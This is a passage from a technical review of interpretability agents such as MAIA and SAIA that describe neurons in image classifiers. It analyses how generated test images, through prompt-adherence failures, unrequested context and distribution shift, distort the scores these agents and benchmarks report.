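MAIA clearly beat MILAN, but its score of 0.53 against the experts is too close to 0.5 to show that it is better than they are. The experts described about 21 of these units. With ten judges per unit, that gives roughly 210 choices and a 95% margin of error of about 0.07, even if every choice was independent. The paper reports a margin of 0.001, which would require almost a million choices. The experts also beat MILAN by more than MAIA did, although that comparison covers fewer units.

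A forced choice measures only which description is closer to the truth. If the rule is "dog on a leash", "dog" would beat "outdoor scene" even though both are wrong.

### What limited MAIA

To find out which tools matter, Rott Shaham and colleagues tested three versions of MAIA on the units that the experts had described. One used only photographs, one used only generated images, and one used the newer image generator DALL-E 3 in place of Stable Diffusion.

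| Model | Photographs only | Generated images only | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 3.53 / 1.54 | 3.56 / 1.33 | 4.64 / 1.53 |
| DINO | 1.48 / −0.37 | 1.98 / −0.23 | 1.88 / −0.27 |
| CLIP | 2.34 / 1.90 | 3.62 / 1.75 | 4.34 / 1.90 |

The MAIA paper reports that MAIA does best when it starts with photographs and then tests generated images. Using DALL-E 3 greatly improved results for two of the three models, so the quality of the tools was probably limiting MAIA's performance. The table may overstate this effect, because the DALL-E 3 version could apparently also use photographs and the version in the middle column could not.

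Both original image tools made mistakes that misled MAIA. Stable Diffusion tended to attach a property to the wrong object, and InstructPix2Pix handled unusual changes poorly, such as replacing a person with a vase. Requests to remove something failed more often than requests to replace it, so MAIA is instructed to ask for replacements, such as a plain shirt in place of a bowtie.

Other failures came from MAIA's own decisions. In one case, it generated an underwater image that activated a unit more than any of the photographs did, then stopped and returned a description specific to that image without testing a more general one. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias and also warn that MAIA draws conclusions from small samples. If only half of the images that fit a description activate a unit, a test with one image will seem to confirm the description half the time, while five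 test images will all activate the unit only about 3% of the time.

MAIA's instructions may have made this worse. They require it to revise its hypotheses only when new images activate the unit more strongly than earlier ones did. But the most informative result in the leash example was the sofa dog's activation of zero. An agent that followed the instructions strictly would ignore that result and keep looking for stronger activations.

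### Using the descriptions

In a more practical test, Rott Shaham and colleagues examined whether MAIA's judgments could improve a classifier. They used Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds in which each breed mostly appears against one background in training and a different one in testing. A classifier that relies on the background therefore fails on the test images. When asked which of 50 units from the last layer of a ResNet-18 responded to a single breed against any background, MAIA chose 22.

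A simple classifier that used only those 22 units reached 83.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.1% for the original network. It reached 75.7% with 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method and 70.5% with 22 random ones. A method with access to training images that had balanced backgrounds reached 86.5%.

This is good evidence that MAIA found something real about these units, because the final scoring used neither GPT-4 nor the descriptions. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated every image in Spawrious, and MAIA tested the units with images from version 1.5. The network had therefore learned from images much like MAIA's test images, so MAIA might do worse with a network trained on photographs.

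### SAIA and self-evaluation

MAIA decides for itself when it has enough evidence. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a test that the agent must pass before it can stop. Its agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SAIA looks for other attributes that raise a classifier's score for an object, such as flowers that raise the score for "vase".

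SAIA first experiments much as MAIA does and reaches a conclusion. Then a self-evaluation begins:

1. A separate copy of the language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All 20 include the object, but only the first ten include the suspected attribute.
2. An image generator draws the pictures, and SAIA records their scores.
3. If the two averages are far enough apart, SAIA returns its conclusion.
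4. Otherwise, it compares the unexpected scores with those of ten top-scoring photographs, lists new hypotheses and starts another round.

The low-scoring images make this a harder test than MAIA's red bus because they almost match the conclusion. If the conclusion is "vase with flowers", they show vases without flowers. In one run, SAIA concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. In the self-evaluation, the highest scores came from images of a child playing with the bear, so SAIA next tested whether a child playing with the bear raised the score.

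The instructions for step 4 present the conclusion as a hypothesis from "a fellow scientist", which may make the model more likely to criticise it. SAIA stops after at most ten rounds, and most runs need two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

### Testing SAIA on 130 constructed models

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models built to score an object higher when a certain attribute is also present. For example, one detects birds and scores them higher on a beach. Each model combines Grounding DINO, which finds the object, with a second network that checks for the attribute. If both are present, the model returns Grounding DINO's score. If only the object is present, it lowers that score by an amount that depends on a setting called α.

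The paper's explanations of α conflict. In the main text, the model multiplies the score by α, but a higher α means a stronger preference for the attribute. Multiplying by 0.9 would hardly lower the score at all. An appendix describes α = 1.0 as no discount but also reports that accuracy falls slightly at low values of α and collapses above 0.5. The results make sense if α is the fraction that the model removes:

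score without the attribute = (1 − α) · detector's score

A score of 0.8 falls to 0.08 with α = 0.9 but only to 0.4 with α = 0.5, and the smaller drop makes the preference harder to notice.

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives: a MILAN-style method that sees only the top-scoring images, a MAIA-style agent with SAIA's language model and tools, and the best of ten runs of that agent. They tested each description by counting how many of 20 newly generated images scored high or low as it predicted. SAIA improved over its rounds and beat all three. The comparison with the best of ten runs is the most useful because it suggests that SAIA's advantage doesn't come only from having more attempts.

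GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true rule at α = 0.9 and chose SAIA's over each alternative in 59–62% of cases, a consistent but modest advantage.

SAIA did worse on models that reverse a stereotype, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations limit which hypotheses it generates. Models that follow the usual stereotypes are therefore a weak test of an agent, because it could guess that a tie detector responds more strongly to ties worn by men without running any experiments.

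### Why "or" is harder than "and"

Ten other models each responded to two attributes. Five gave a full score only when both were present, such as a wooden bench on a beach, and the other five gave a full score when either was present. The table shows how many models in each group of five each agent got right.

| Attributes found | MAIA-style, both needed | SAIA, both needed | MAIA-style, either enough | SAIA, either enough |
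|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| One | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models in the first group and one of the five in the second, while the MAIA-style agent never found both. The first group's result is reasonable evidence that self-evaluation helps when both attributes are needed, but a difference of one model in the second group shows very little.

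The design of the self-evaluation explains much of the difference. Suppose the agent concludes that a bench detector prefers wooden benches, but the true rule is "wooden and on a beach". The ten images that should score high if the agent were right show wooden benches in various places. Most are not on a beach, so they score low and the conclusion fails.

If the rule is "wooden or on a beach", all ten wooden benches score high, and the ten metal or stone benches score low unless one happens to be on a beach. The conclusion passes, and the agent never discovers that the beach matters. Li and colleagues also suspect that their agent stops once it has found one attribute, and they propose an experimental design that would force it to look for more.

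SAIA missed the real bench rule differently, concluding that the detector responded more strongly to traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. It probably made this mistake because such benches are often wooden.

### What the agent's own generator can hide

An agent that uses the same image generator to study a classifier and to test its own conclusions can mistake a bias in the generator for a bias in the classifier. Suppose a tie detector gives higher scores to images of men, and the generator draws men in nine out of ten office images but in only three out of ten images of other places. The agent concludes that the detector gives higher scores to offices. When the agent tests this on ten generated images of each kind, nine of the office images score high and seven of the others score low, so 16 of the 20 images match a false prediction. With photographs that showed equal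 numbers of men and women in both places, only about ten of 20 would match.

Li and colleagues tested a version of this on a tie detector that responded more strongly to ties worn by men. Whenever SAIA's image prompt mentioned "a person", they changed it to "a man" in a fixed share of cases and to "a woman" in the rest. SAIA identified the bias at all five settings, from 0% men to 100%. It needed more rounds when the images showed mostly men, because images in which only men wear ties can't show that the detector responds differently to women.

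SAIA could still avoid this bias by asking for a woman, because the researchers changed only the words "a person". A bias in something the agent doesn't specify, such as the lighting or the distance from the camera, would be harder to discover. The experiment also covered only one detector.

In another test, Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's prompts with blank ones, so the generator drew unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem in 80% of these trials. It sometimes edited a top-scoring photograph instead, which the original MAIA could not do. These errors were obvious, however, and subtler ones, such as a vase with the wrong kind of flower, would be easier to miss.

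Li and colleagues also used photographs to check some of SAIA's findings about existing models. They selected photographs with and without the preferred attribute, such as a classroom for "teacher" or a crosswalk for "pedestrian". Each table cell gives the average score with the attribute, then without it.

| Concept | Model | Generated images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
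| Scientist | CLIP | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass | CLIP | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Biker | YOLOv8 | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian | YOLOv8 | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

Li and colleagues consider these results strong support for their findings because every difference has the same direction on photographs. The sizes of the differences are much less consistent. For CLIP, all three differences shrank, and the one for wine glasses almost disappeared. For YOLOv8, an object detector, both differences grew. Some of that growth may have other causes, because photographs of pedestrians at crosswalks may also show people who are closer or easier to see.

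### Whether the test units are realistic

Both benchmarks use detectors to imitate learned units, so researchers can check whether an agent's answer is right and measure the rates for "and" and "or" rules. But the imitations are probably easier to describe than most learned units.

Rott Shaham and colleagues included only concepts that the detector could find reliably, most of which have a common name. They acknowledge that this excludes units that respond to edges, or to a pattern such as the spokes shared by flowers and bicycle wheels. Image generators can also draw most nameable objects, so the benchmark largely avoids concepts that are hard to name or hard to draw.

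The artificial units also combine concepts more simply than learned units do. A learned unit can respond to several concepts with different strengths, like Oikarinen and Weng's unit for snow and dog-like animals. An artificial "dog or car" unit treats both concepts the same way and, if it detects both, averages the two confidences. In a learned unit, the two contributions might add up, or one might suppress the other. The artificial units don't test whether an agent can handle such cases.

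The comparison with human experts also shows that success on a benchmark built from detectors doesn't guarantee success on learned units. MAIA matched the experts on artificial units but did worse than they did on units from ResNet-152, particularly in the third block. Differences in scoring could explain some of this gap.

### Smaller, open agents

An agent takes too long to describe every unit in a large network. At 30 minutes per unit, the 2,048 channels in the last block of ResNet-50 would take about six weeks on one machine. *AnyBottle* avoids this problem by first narrowing 8,192 learned feature directions to those that a classifier needs for a particular task. This left 34 for a set of ten ImageNet classes and 447 for photographs of skin lesions.

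To describe features, *AnyBottle* uses OpenMAIA, a 2025 version of MAIA that runs on open models. The language model is Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough to run locally, and two FLUX models generate and edit the images. The agent also gets a map of where in each image the feature is active, and it can run for up to 25 rounds.

Its instructions address some of MAIA's weaknesses. The agent must treat a label such as "dog" as only a starting point and find out whether shape, texture, colour, one part of the object or the background causes the activation. It could recolour the dog, for example, or keep its outline and change its fur. The agent must also report how confident it is and whether it has tested the description or only looked at photographs.

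Other compromises weaken the evidence. The small model cannot hold many images in memory, so it starts with a written summary of the top four photographs instead of the photographs themselves. If the summary leaves out the leash, the agent has no reason to test it. The instructions also allow the agent to answer without running any experiments if the photographs seem decisive.

One feature received the name "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", although several of the images that activate it most strongly seem to show a chainsaw handle. *AnyBottle* attributes the error to the name, not the feature, which consistently responds to objects with a handle. The study doesn't measure how often the names are right and recommends that a person review them.

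### Whether the experiments help

An agent that runs many experiments may be no better than a language model given a fixed set of results. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), including several of MAIA's creators, tested this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They studied components of language models, mainly attention heads, which move information between words.

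For six tasks that researchers had already analysed, the agent designed its own experiments and described what each component did. It used an average of 14 tool calls per component. For comparison, the same language model received a standard set of results and answered once. Both reproduced the published descriptions fairly well, and the agent was no better overall.

Haklay and colleagues give several reasons not to take these scores at face value:

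- Claude had memorised some of the answers. Without running any experiments, it could list the components involved in one well-known task and what each one did.
- Some published descriptions were doubtful. One head supposedly attended to the previous word, but that word received the most attention in only 42% of 150 new texts.
- The scores ignored the route to an answer, so a lucky guess counted as much as a careful series of tests.

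To see whether memory alone explained the results, the researchers mixed more and more noise into the experimental data for the memorised task. Accuracy changed little at first and fell sharply when noise made up more than 70% of the mixture. The model was therefore using the data, but the test can't show how much its memory also helped.

Another 2026 study, *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents*, found that experimenting helped. Its agent proposes competing explanations and tests them with targeted prompts. The resulting explanations of features in Gemma-2 models were better than those from a single pass. The two studies explain different things and score the explanations differently, so the value of experiments may depend on the task.

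MAIA's lead over MILAN is similarly ambiguous, because MAIA has a much stronger language model and can also run experiments. The version limited to photographs gives some idea of the language model's contribution. On ResNet-152, its positive images averaged 3.53, almost the same as the 3.56 for the version that used only generated images. On CLIP, the version with generated images did much better, averaging 3.62 against 2.34. Experiments therefore seem to help more in some networks than in others.

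A fairer test would compare how well the same language model describes units when it designs its own experiments and when it reads the results for an equal number of images chosen in advance. The units should have no published descriptions that the model could have memorised, and the final descriptions should be scored on both new photographs and images from a generator that the agent has not used.

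## When the generated image does not match the description

Suppose a unit responds to dogs on leashes, and an experimenter generates 50 images from the correct description. If half of the dogs have no leash, the unit stays inactive on those images and the correct description gets a low score. Prompt adherence, or how closely an image matches its prompt, is therefore a confound in every test on generated images. A wrong description can also pass if the generator adds something that the prompt did not mention and the unit responds to the addition.

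### How images miss the prompt

Image generators often leave out one of two requested objects. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tested this with prompts that named two objects, such as a baseball bat and a bear. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator that MAIA used, included both objects in only 38% of its images. An image generated from a description such as "dog on a leash" may likewise lack the dog or the leash.

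A generator can also draw every requested object but give a property to the wrong thing. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish swapping, in which two objects exchange colours, from leakage, in which a colour spreads to the background. A prompt for a brown dog and a black cat may produce a black dog and a brown cat, and that image can't show whether a unit responds to brown dogs.

Image generators sometimes draw objects that the prompt says to leave out. *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) compares images from prompts such as "a desk without a lamp" with images from matching positive prompts. Depending on the generator, the negated concept appeared under both prompts in 8–19% of cases and was only partly suppressed in another 9–25%. Specificity tests need images that lack the concept. SAIA's self-evaluation, for instance, relies on images of vases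 without flowers, and if the generator adds flowers anyway, a correct conclusion fails the test. Naming something that can be drawn, such as an empty vase, is probably safer.

Counts and positions are also unreliable. Given prompts for at most four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the right number in 35% of images. It arranged two objects correctly in 4%. Another early generator, IF-XL, tended to put the first object in the prompt on the left, even when the prompt placed it on the right. If a unit responds to a dog on the right and the prompt names the dog first, most of the test images would show the dog on the left.

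When a word has several meanings, the generated image may show the wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues changed "mouse" to "computer mouse" in their prompts for this reason. In LINE's search for the weightlifting unit, "bar" scored far lower than "barbell", perhaps because many of the generated images showed bars that serve drinks. The experimenter can avoid this problem by generating images for each meaning separately.

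Rare concepts are a problem if the generator saw few examples of them in training, though generators can handle rarer concepts than one might expect. Kopf and colleagues used SDXL to draw "half track", a military vehicle with wheels in front and tracks behind, and the matching output unit of ResNet-18 had an AUC of 0.9998 on these images. Zaigrajew and colleagues expect more problems in specialised fields such as medical and satellite imaging.

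Textures and abstract labels are the hardest to judge. A prompt for "horizontal stripes" may produce a striped shirt, which adds a sleeve and a collar to the image. It isn't clear what a correct image would look like for "white areas", "similar patterns" or "nothing", all of which MILAN has produced. LINE proposed "weighted axis" for the weightlifting unit, and SDXL failed to draw anything that matched it.

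### How often current generators miss

Ghosh and colleagues built a benchmark from such prompts, also called *GenEval*. It has 553 short prompts in six categories, with four images for each prompt. An object detector finds the objects, simple rules check their number and position, and CLIP identifies their colours. An image counts as correct only if it matches everything in the prompt. In the table below, the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL come from Ghosh and colleagues, and the others come from *Mage-Flow* (2026), a report on a newer generator.

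| Generator | One object | Two objects | Count | Colour | Position | Two colours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97% | 38% | 35% | 76% | 4% | 6% | 43% |
| SDXL | 98% | 74% | 39% | 85% | 15% | 23% | 55% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 98% | 81% | 74% | 79% | 22% | 45% | 66% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 92% | 89% | 88% | 76% | 77% | 87% |
| FLUX.2 dev | 100% | 99% | 79% | 93% | 73% | 78% | 87% |
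| Nano Banana Pro | 100% | 96% | 71% | 84% | 86% | 65% | 83% |

The first column matters most for neuron studies, because most describers return a single noun. Even the oldest generator in the table almost always drew a single common object, so poor adherence is unlikely to explain a low score on "dog". It is a more plausible explanation when a description combines objects, colours or positions, though much less so with the newer generators.

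The scores for new generators are probably too low. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human judgments of the same kind of images. The automatic score was 3.1 percentage points below the human score for SDXL and 17.7 points below it for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (75.4% against 93.1%). The detector was trained on an older collection of photographs, which rarely show objects the way newer generators draw them. Similarly, in *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 images that GenEval's checker had rejected and judged 190 correct.

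Kamath and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark, with 800 prompts that combine three to ten elements, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". They had people judge half of it. The last column gives the share of prompts for which every element was right.

| Generator | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 74.1% | 42.4% | 28.7% | 16.0% | 28.9% | 4.3% |
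| FLUX.1 dev | 88.4% | 68.3% | 55.6% | 37.0% | 44.4% | 15.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1% | 85.6% | 70.3% | 60.2% | 71.1% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0% | 91.4% | 70.1% | 70.2% | 86.7% | 31.0% |

Image generators also make more mistakes when the prompt is longer. With three elements in the prompt, SDXL rendered all of them correctly 24% of the time and Gemini 58%. With seven, the rates fell to 0% and 18%. A long description such as "a small brown dog chasing two white sheep" is therefore at a disadvantage before the unit's response is measured, because the image is more likely to be wrong. Newer models haven't completely solved this problem. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2 dev had an average score of at least 0.95 over four random seeds on only 18.8% of the prompts.

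*Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) describes T2I-CompBench++, another widely used benchmark, as having 2,394 validation prompts in eight categories. The categories include shape and texture, which GenEval leaves out, but the prompts test whether a texture is on the right object, so a good score would not show that a generator can draw a texture by itself.

The hardest current test is *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), whose 801 prompts have strict requirements, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. Nano Banana Pro met all of a prompt's requirements 23.9% of the time, GPT-Image-2.5 14.9% and FLUX.2 dev 3.5%. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote a program to draw each picture, reached 40.5%, although its pictures were less attractive. Few neuron descriptions are this demanding, but for units that seem to respond to a number or an angle, the result supports drawing images with a program instead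 of a diffusion model.

### What failed images do to a score

The effect on AUC is easy to derive. Let q be the share of generated images that show the concept, and suppose that the rest activate the unit no more and no less than the controls do. With probability q, a randomly chosen generated image shows the concept and beats a randomly chosen control at the true rate. Otherwise, it is effectively another control and wins half the time. So

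measured AUC = q · (true AUC) + (1 − q) · 0.5

If the true AUC is 0.95 and only 40% of the images show the concept, the measured AUC is 0.4 · 0.95 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.68. MAD shrinks even more simply, because the failed images add nothing to the difference between the means:

measured MAD = q · (true MAD)

| Images that show the concept | Measured AUC | Measured MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 4.0 |
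| 80% | 0.86 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.59 | 0.8 |

This dilution can cause a worse description to score higher than a better one if the worse one is easier to draw. A description with a true AUC of 0.95 and 40% usable images scores 0.68, while one with a true AUC of 0.75 and 90% usable images scores 0.725.

Since the true AUC can't exceed 1, the formula also implies that q is at least 2 · (measured AUC) − 1. In Kopf and colleagues' check, the correct labels of ResNet-18's output units had an average AUC of 0.98, so at least 96% of SDXL's images must have shown the right class or something close enough to activate the unit.

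The assumption that failed images have an AUC of 0.5 is often wrong. If a prompt for a poodle produces a terrier, a unit that responds to all dogs will still activate, and the score barely falls. The score falls by more than the formula predicts when a prompt for "nothing" produces a blank wall, because a unit that detects objects may respond less to the wall than to an average photograph. Replacing 0.5 with the AUC of the failed images alone covers both cases, but those images have to be identified first.

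### Context that nobody asked for

If nearly every image generated from the prompt "a dog" shows a dog on grass, the images test "dog" and "grass" together. Checking that each image contains a dog will not reveal this, because the images all match the prompt.

The dilution formula also applies when the generated images contain something the description does not mention. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, with an AUC of 0.95, and 90% of the generated dog images show grass. The wrong description "dog" then gets an AUC of 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.905. That would be a good result for most describers, and generating more dog images would not lower it.

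Some adherence tests also look for content that the prompt did not request. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) deducts points for invented objects as well as missing ones. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a vision-language model to answer four yes-or-no questions about each image to find unrequested visual styles. In a neuron study, the questions could come from the unit's top-activating photographs. If those show dogs, grass and leashes, the experimenter should count all three in the generated images, even if the description names only one.

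Once the experimenter knows what the generator tends to add, they can vary it in the prompts, for example by asking for a dog on a sofa, on a beach, or in a kitchen. Each prompt then names two things instead of one, which is harder to generate correctly. On GenEval's two-object prompts, SDXL succeeded 74% of the time and FLUX.2 dev 99%, so this control is much more practical with a newer generator.

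### Whether "white areas" is a bad description

Kopf and colleagues partly blame abstract labels for MILAN's low scores in the CoSy benchmark, and the dilution formula can test that explanation. In ResNet-18, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.93 and MILAN 0.61. If MILAN's descriptions were as good as CLIP-Dissect's and the gap came only from the images, q would have to be (0.61 − 0.5) / (0.93 − 0.5), or about 26%. In four of the other models, it would be between 11% and 36%.

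So the generator would have to fail on roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of MILAN's images. That could happen if most of the labels resembled "similar patterns", but Kopf and colleagues give only examples of such labels and don't report how many there are. Since SDXL draws ordinary objects reliably, dilution probably explains part of MILAN's deficit and wrong descriptions explain the rest.

In the sixth model, ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.44. Dilution alone can't push a score below 0.5 unless the true AUC is below 0.5. With only 50 units, the low score could be due to chance. It could also be that images made from vague labels activate late units less than ordinary photographs do.

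Dilution is an even weaker explanation for the fall in scores towards the early layers of ResNet-18. INVERT's scores fell there too, even though its labels are dataset classes that SDXL draws well. If q stays close to 100% in every layer, something else must lower the score. The most likely cause is that a list of object names contains no good label for a unit that detects an edge or a colour. The generator's weakness with simple patterns matters only for describers that name patterns.

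Kopf and colleagues also defend the low scores on principle. They argue that a description should be understandable to people, so if a concept is too abstract to draw, the difficulty partly reflects the quality of the description. This is convincing for "nothing" and "similar patterns", because a main purpose of a description is to help people predict which photographs will activate a unit, and nobody could do that with either phrase.

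It is less convincing for "white areas". People can easily sort photographs by how much white they contain, so the phrase makes a clear prediction that may be true. CoSy's score can't distinguish a description that is hard for SDXL to draw from one that is hard for people to understand. An experimenter can check this by having several people mark which of 100 photographs fit the description. If they agree, the description is clear enough to test, and the experimenter should find a better source of images. For "white areas", a program that draws white patches of different sizes would be enough.

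Even perfect images would not give "white areas" a high AUC, because many of the control photographs also contain white areas, just as some of ImageNet's photographs contain dogs. If 60% of the controls contained white areas, a perfect description would score 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.70. Before concluding that a description of a common colour or texture is wrong, a researcher should therefore compare its score with the highest AUC it could get, instead of with 1.

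### Checking the images

The simplest remedy is to check the images by eye. At three seconds each, checking 50 images for each of 100 descriptions takes a little over four hours. The person checking should not see the activations, or they may be tempted to reject images whose activations contradict the description. People also disagree about what counts as a match. Pairs of annotators in Ghosh and colleagues' study agreed on 88% of images, and in Kamath and colleagues' study of GenEval, all three annotators agreed on 85.1%.

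An object detector is faster and shows where it found each object, but it can check only for what it was trained to detect. GenEval's detector recognizes 80 kinds of object, so it can't confirm a "short dense coat". It also makes more mistakes on overlapping objects and simple drawings.

Question answering works for far more descriptions. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model turns the prompt into short questions, a vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the expected ones. For "a dog on a leash", the questions might be "Is there a dog?", "Is there a leash?" and "Is the leash attached to the dog?" *TIFA* found that this score agreed with human ratings much better than CLIPScore, which measures how similar CLIP finds the image and the prompt.

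VQAScore is the model's probability of answering "yes" to a single question about the whole prompt. Soft-TIFA, by Kamath and colleagues, also uses the model's probabilities, but with a separate question for each element, as in TIFA. It takes their geometric mean, so one clear failure pulls the score close to zero. In one of their examples, an image had the wrong numbers of bicycles and cows but got the other five elements right. The arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01. Compared with human verdicts on whole prompts, Soft-TIFA had an AUC of 0.945, VQAScore 0.924 and TIFA 0.916.

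A neuron study needs the strict score. Abdoli and colleagues give an example in which FLUX.2 drew a green mailbox with four wheels, snow on both sides of the road and the right address on the sign. The image met seven of the eight requirements but missed the main one, that the mailbox should look like a car. If a unit is described as "car-shaped mailbox", that image should count as a failure.

Hu and colleagues found that their model often gave wrong answers when asked directly whether, for example, there were eight blue caps. Their system instead draws a box around each cap, has the model confirm each box, and counts the boxes with a program. If it can't place the boxes, it leaves the image out. Excluding these images avoids unreliable verdicts, but they tend to have small, overlapping or camouflaged objects, so the remaining sample favours clear, simple pictures.

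### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A checker helps only if its errors differ from the generator's, and they may not when GenEval tests Stable Diffusion 1.5. Ghosh and colleagues report that this generator encodes its prompts with CLIP ViT-L/14, the same model GenEval uses to identify colours. If CLIP represents "purple" inaccurately, the generator may draw the wrong colour and the checker may accept it.

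Both the image generator and the model that checks its images can mishandle negation. *NegT2IBench* (2026) warns that vision-language models sometimes report things that aren't in the image, which makes a checker's error look like a generator's. It also found that giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 a text encoder designed to handle negation raised accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%, so the text encoder is not the only cause. *DynEval* (2026) shows an automatic evaluator failing on negation and counting, which generators also get wrong.

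Context can mislead a checker as well. The generator Bagel correctly drew the prompt "toothbrush above a bus", but GenEval's detector labelled the toothbrush a bird. Kamath and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to associate toothbrushes with bathrooms and birds with the sky. Near misses and unusual combinations are the most useful images for testing a description, and a checker that relies on context will tend to reject them.

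The automatic checker can make large errors about actions. On average, people scored four recent generators at 65.0% on verbs such as "chasing", while the checker scored them at 31.4%. Suppose the description "dog chasing a sheep" has a true AUC of 0.80 and 65% of its images are right. The measured AUC is then 0.695. Correcting it with the checker's figure gives 0.5 + 0.195 / 0.314, or 1.12. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so this result is a sign that the estimate of q is wrong, but a smaller error would produce a believable number and go unnoticed.

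Using two models is better than using one. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* puts the same questions to a second judge from another developer, and Abdoli and colleagues have one model write the requirements and another apply them. Neither arrangement guarantees a right answer. In the mailbox example, the second model marked the sign as reading exactly "1118 PRINTERY RD." but also penalised the image for garbled characters on the sign.

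Checkers also become less reliable on images from newer generators. Kamath and colleagues tested three successive versions of the Qwen vision-language model, and each version's outputs matched people's judgments less well on images from generators released after it. Asking about one element at a time reduced this problem. Someone who replaces SDXL with a 2026 generator should therefore update the checker too, and compare its outputs with their own judgments on a few dozen images.

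### Better prompts and several generators

Many recent systems have a language model expand a short prompt before generating the image. In Kamath and colleagues' study, this expansion raised FLUX.1 dev's human-judged score on the original GenEval prompts from 73.1% to 95.3%. On the harder prompts, it raised the share that FLUX.1 dev got completely right from 15.3% to 29.5%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash Image improved only from 31.0% to 32.3%. The gain also depends on which model rewrites the prompt. On Hu and colleagues' prompts, rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's score from 14.9% to 33.0%, while a specialised rewriting model left it almost unchanged at 15.1%.

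Rewriting the prompt has a serious disadvantage for a neuron test because it adds details that the original prompt didn't include. One sample rewrite used by Kamath and colleagues turns "a dog right of a teddy bear" into a golden retriever with shiny fur and a teddy bear on a wooden floor. Another also puts two backpacks on a wooden floor. A score based on 50 images from the first rewrite would apply to golden retrievers on wooden floors, not to dogs in general. If rewriting is necessary, each image should have its own rewrite, with a different breed and setting.

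Using several generators guards against errors specific to any one of them. MAIA did better with a better generator, and LINE's scores depended slightly on whether the search and the benchmark used the same generator. But all eight generators that Kamath and colleagues tested did worse on counts and positions than on objects, so agreement between generators is weak evidence for a description that depends on count or position.

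Whatever the method, a study should report q for each description next to its score. That would show whether "white areas" failed because the unit did not respond to white areas or because the images contained none. Using q to correct the AUC is less reliable. If 20 of 50 images show the concept, the 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.26 to 0.54, so a measured AUC of 0.68 could correspond to a true AUC anywhere from 0.83 to the maximum of 1.

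Scoring only the images that pass the check avoids this calculation but leaves a smaller sample that favours easily recognised examples. The rejected images are still useful. They come from the same prompt and generator as the accepted ones and often share their style and background, so they make a closer comparison than random photographs. If dogs with leashes activate the unit and dogs without leashes from the same prompt do not, the leash is a likely cause. If both groups activate it equally, the description probably includes a feature that isn't needed to activate the unit.

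## Whether units treat generated images like photographs

Even an accurate generated picture of a dog can differ from a photograph of one in framing, style and patterns too faint for people to see. A network trained on photographs may respond to any of these. A systematic difference between the test images and the images a researcher wants to draw conclusions about is called a distribution shift. If the shift changes a unit's activation, a score from generated images doesn't reliably indicate how the unit responds to photographs.

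### A direct comparison on output units

Kopf and colleagues checked for this problem in the same four ImageNet classifiers they used to compare true and random labels. They again used 50 random output units from each classifier and 50 generated images per class. They recorded each unit's activation on the generated images and on photographs of its class, then calculated the MAD between the two sets of activations, which is 0 if their averages are equal.

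The generated images had a slightly higher median activation than photographs in all four models. For the "coffee mug" unit in ResNet-18, the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. Kopf and colleagues call the difference small because 0 lies within one standard deviation of the results, but this criterion is loose. With 50 classes, the standard error of the average is about a seventh of the standard deviation, so a shift of half a standard deviation would meet the criterion and still be 3.5 standard errors from zero. The comparison shows that any general shift is small relative to the differences between classes, and some classes may shift much more than others.

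Output units are also an easier case than hidden units. Training pushes an output unit to respond to every photograph of its class, whatever the pose or background, so it should tolerate a change of style fairly well. Hidden units have no such direct target. The classifiers were also trained on many photographs of every tested class, but there may not have been as many that fit a description such as "short dense coat". The images came from SDXL, an older generator, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

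### Why uniform images raise scores

In the CoSy prompt tests, close-up images had an average CLIP similarity of 0.72 to photographs of the same class and 0.89 to one another. Photographs of a class also differ from one another, and Kopf and colleagues don't report how much, so the gap between the two figures doesn't by itself measure the distribution shift.

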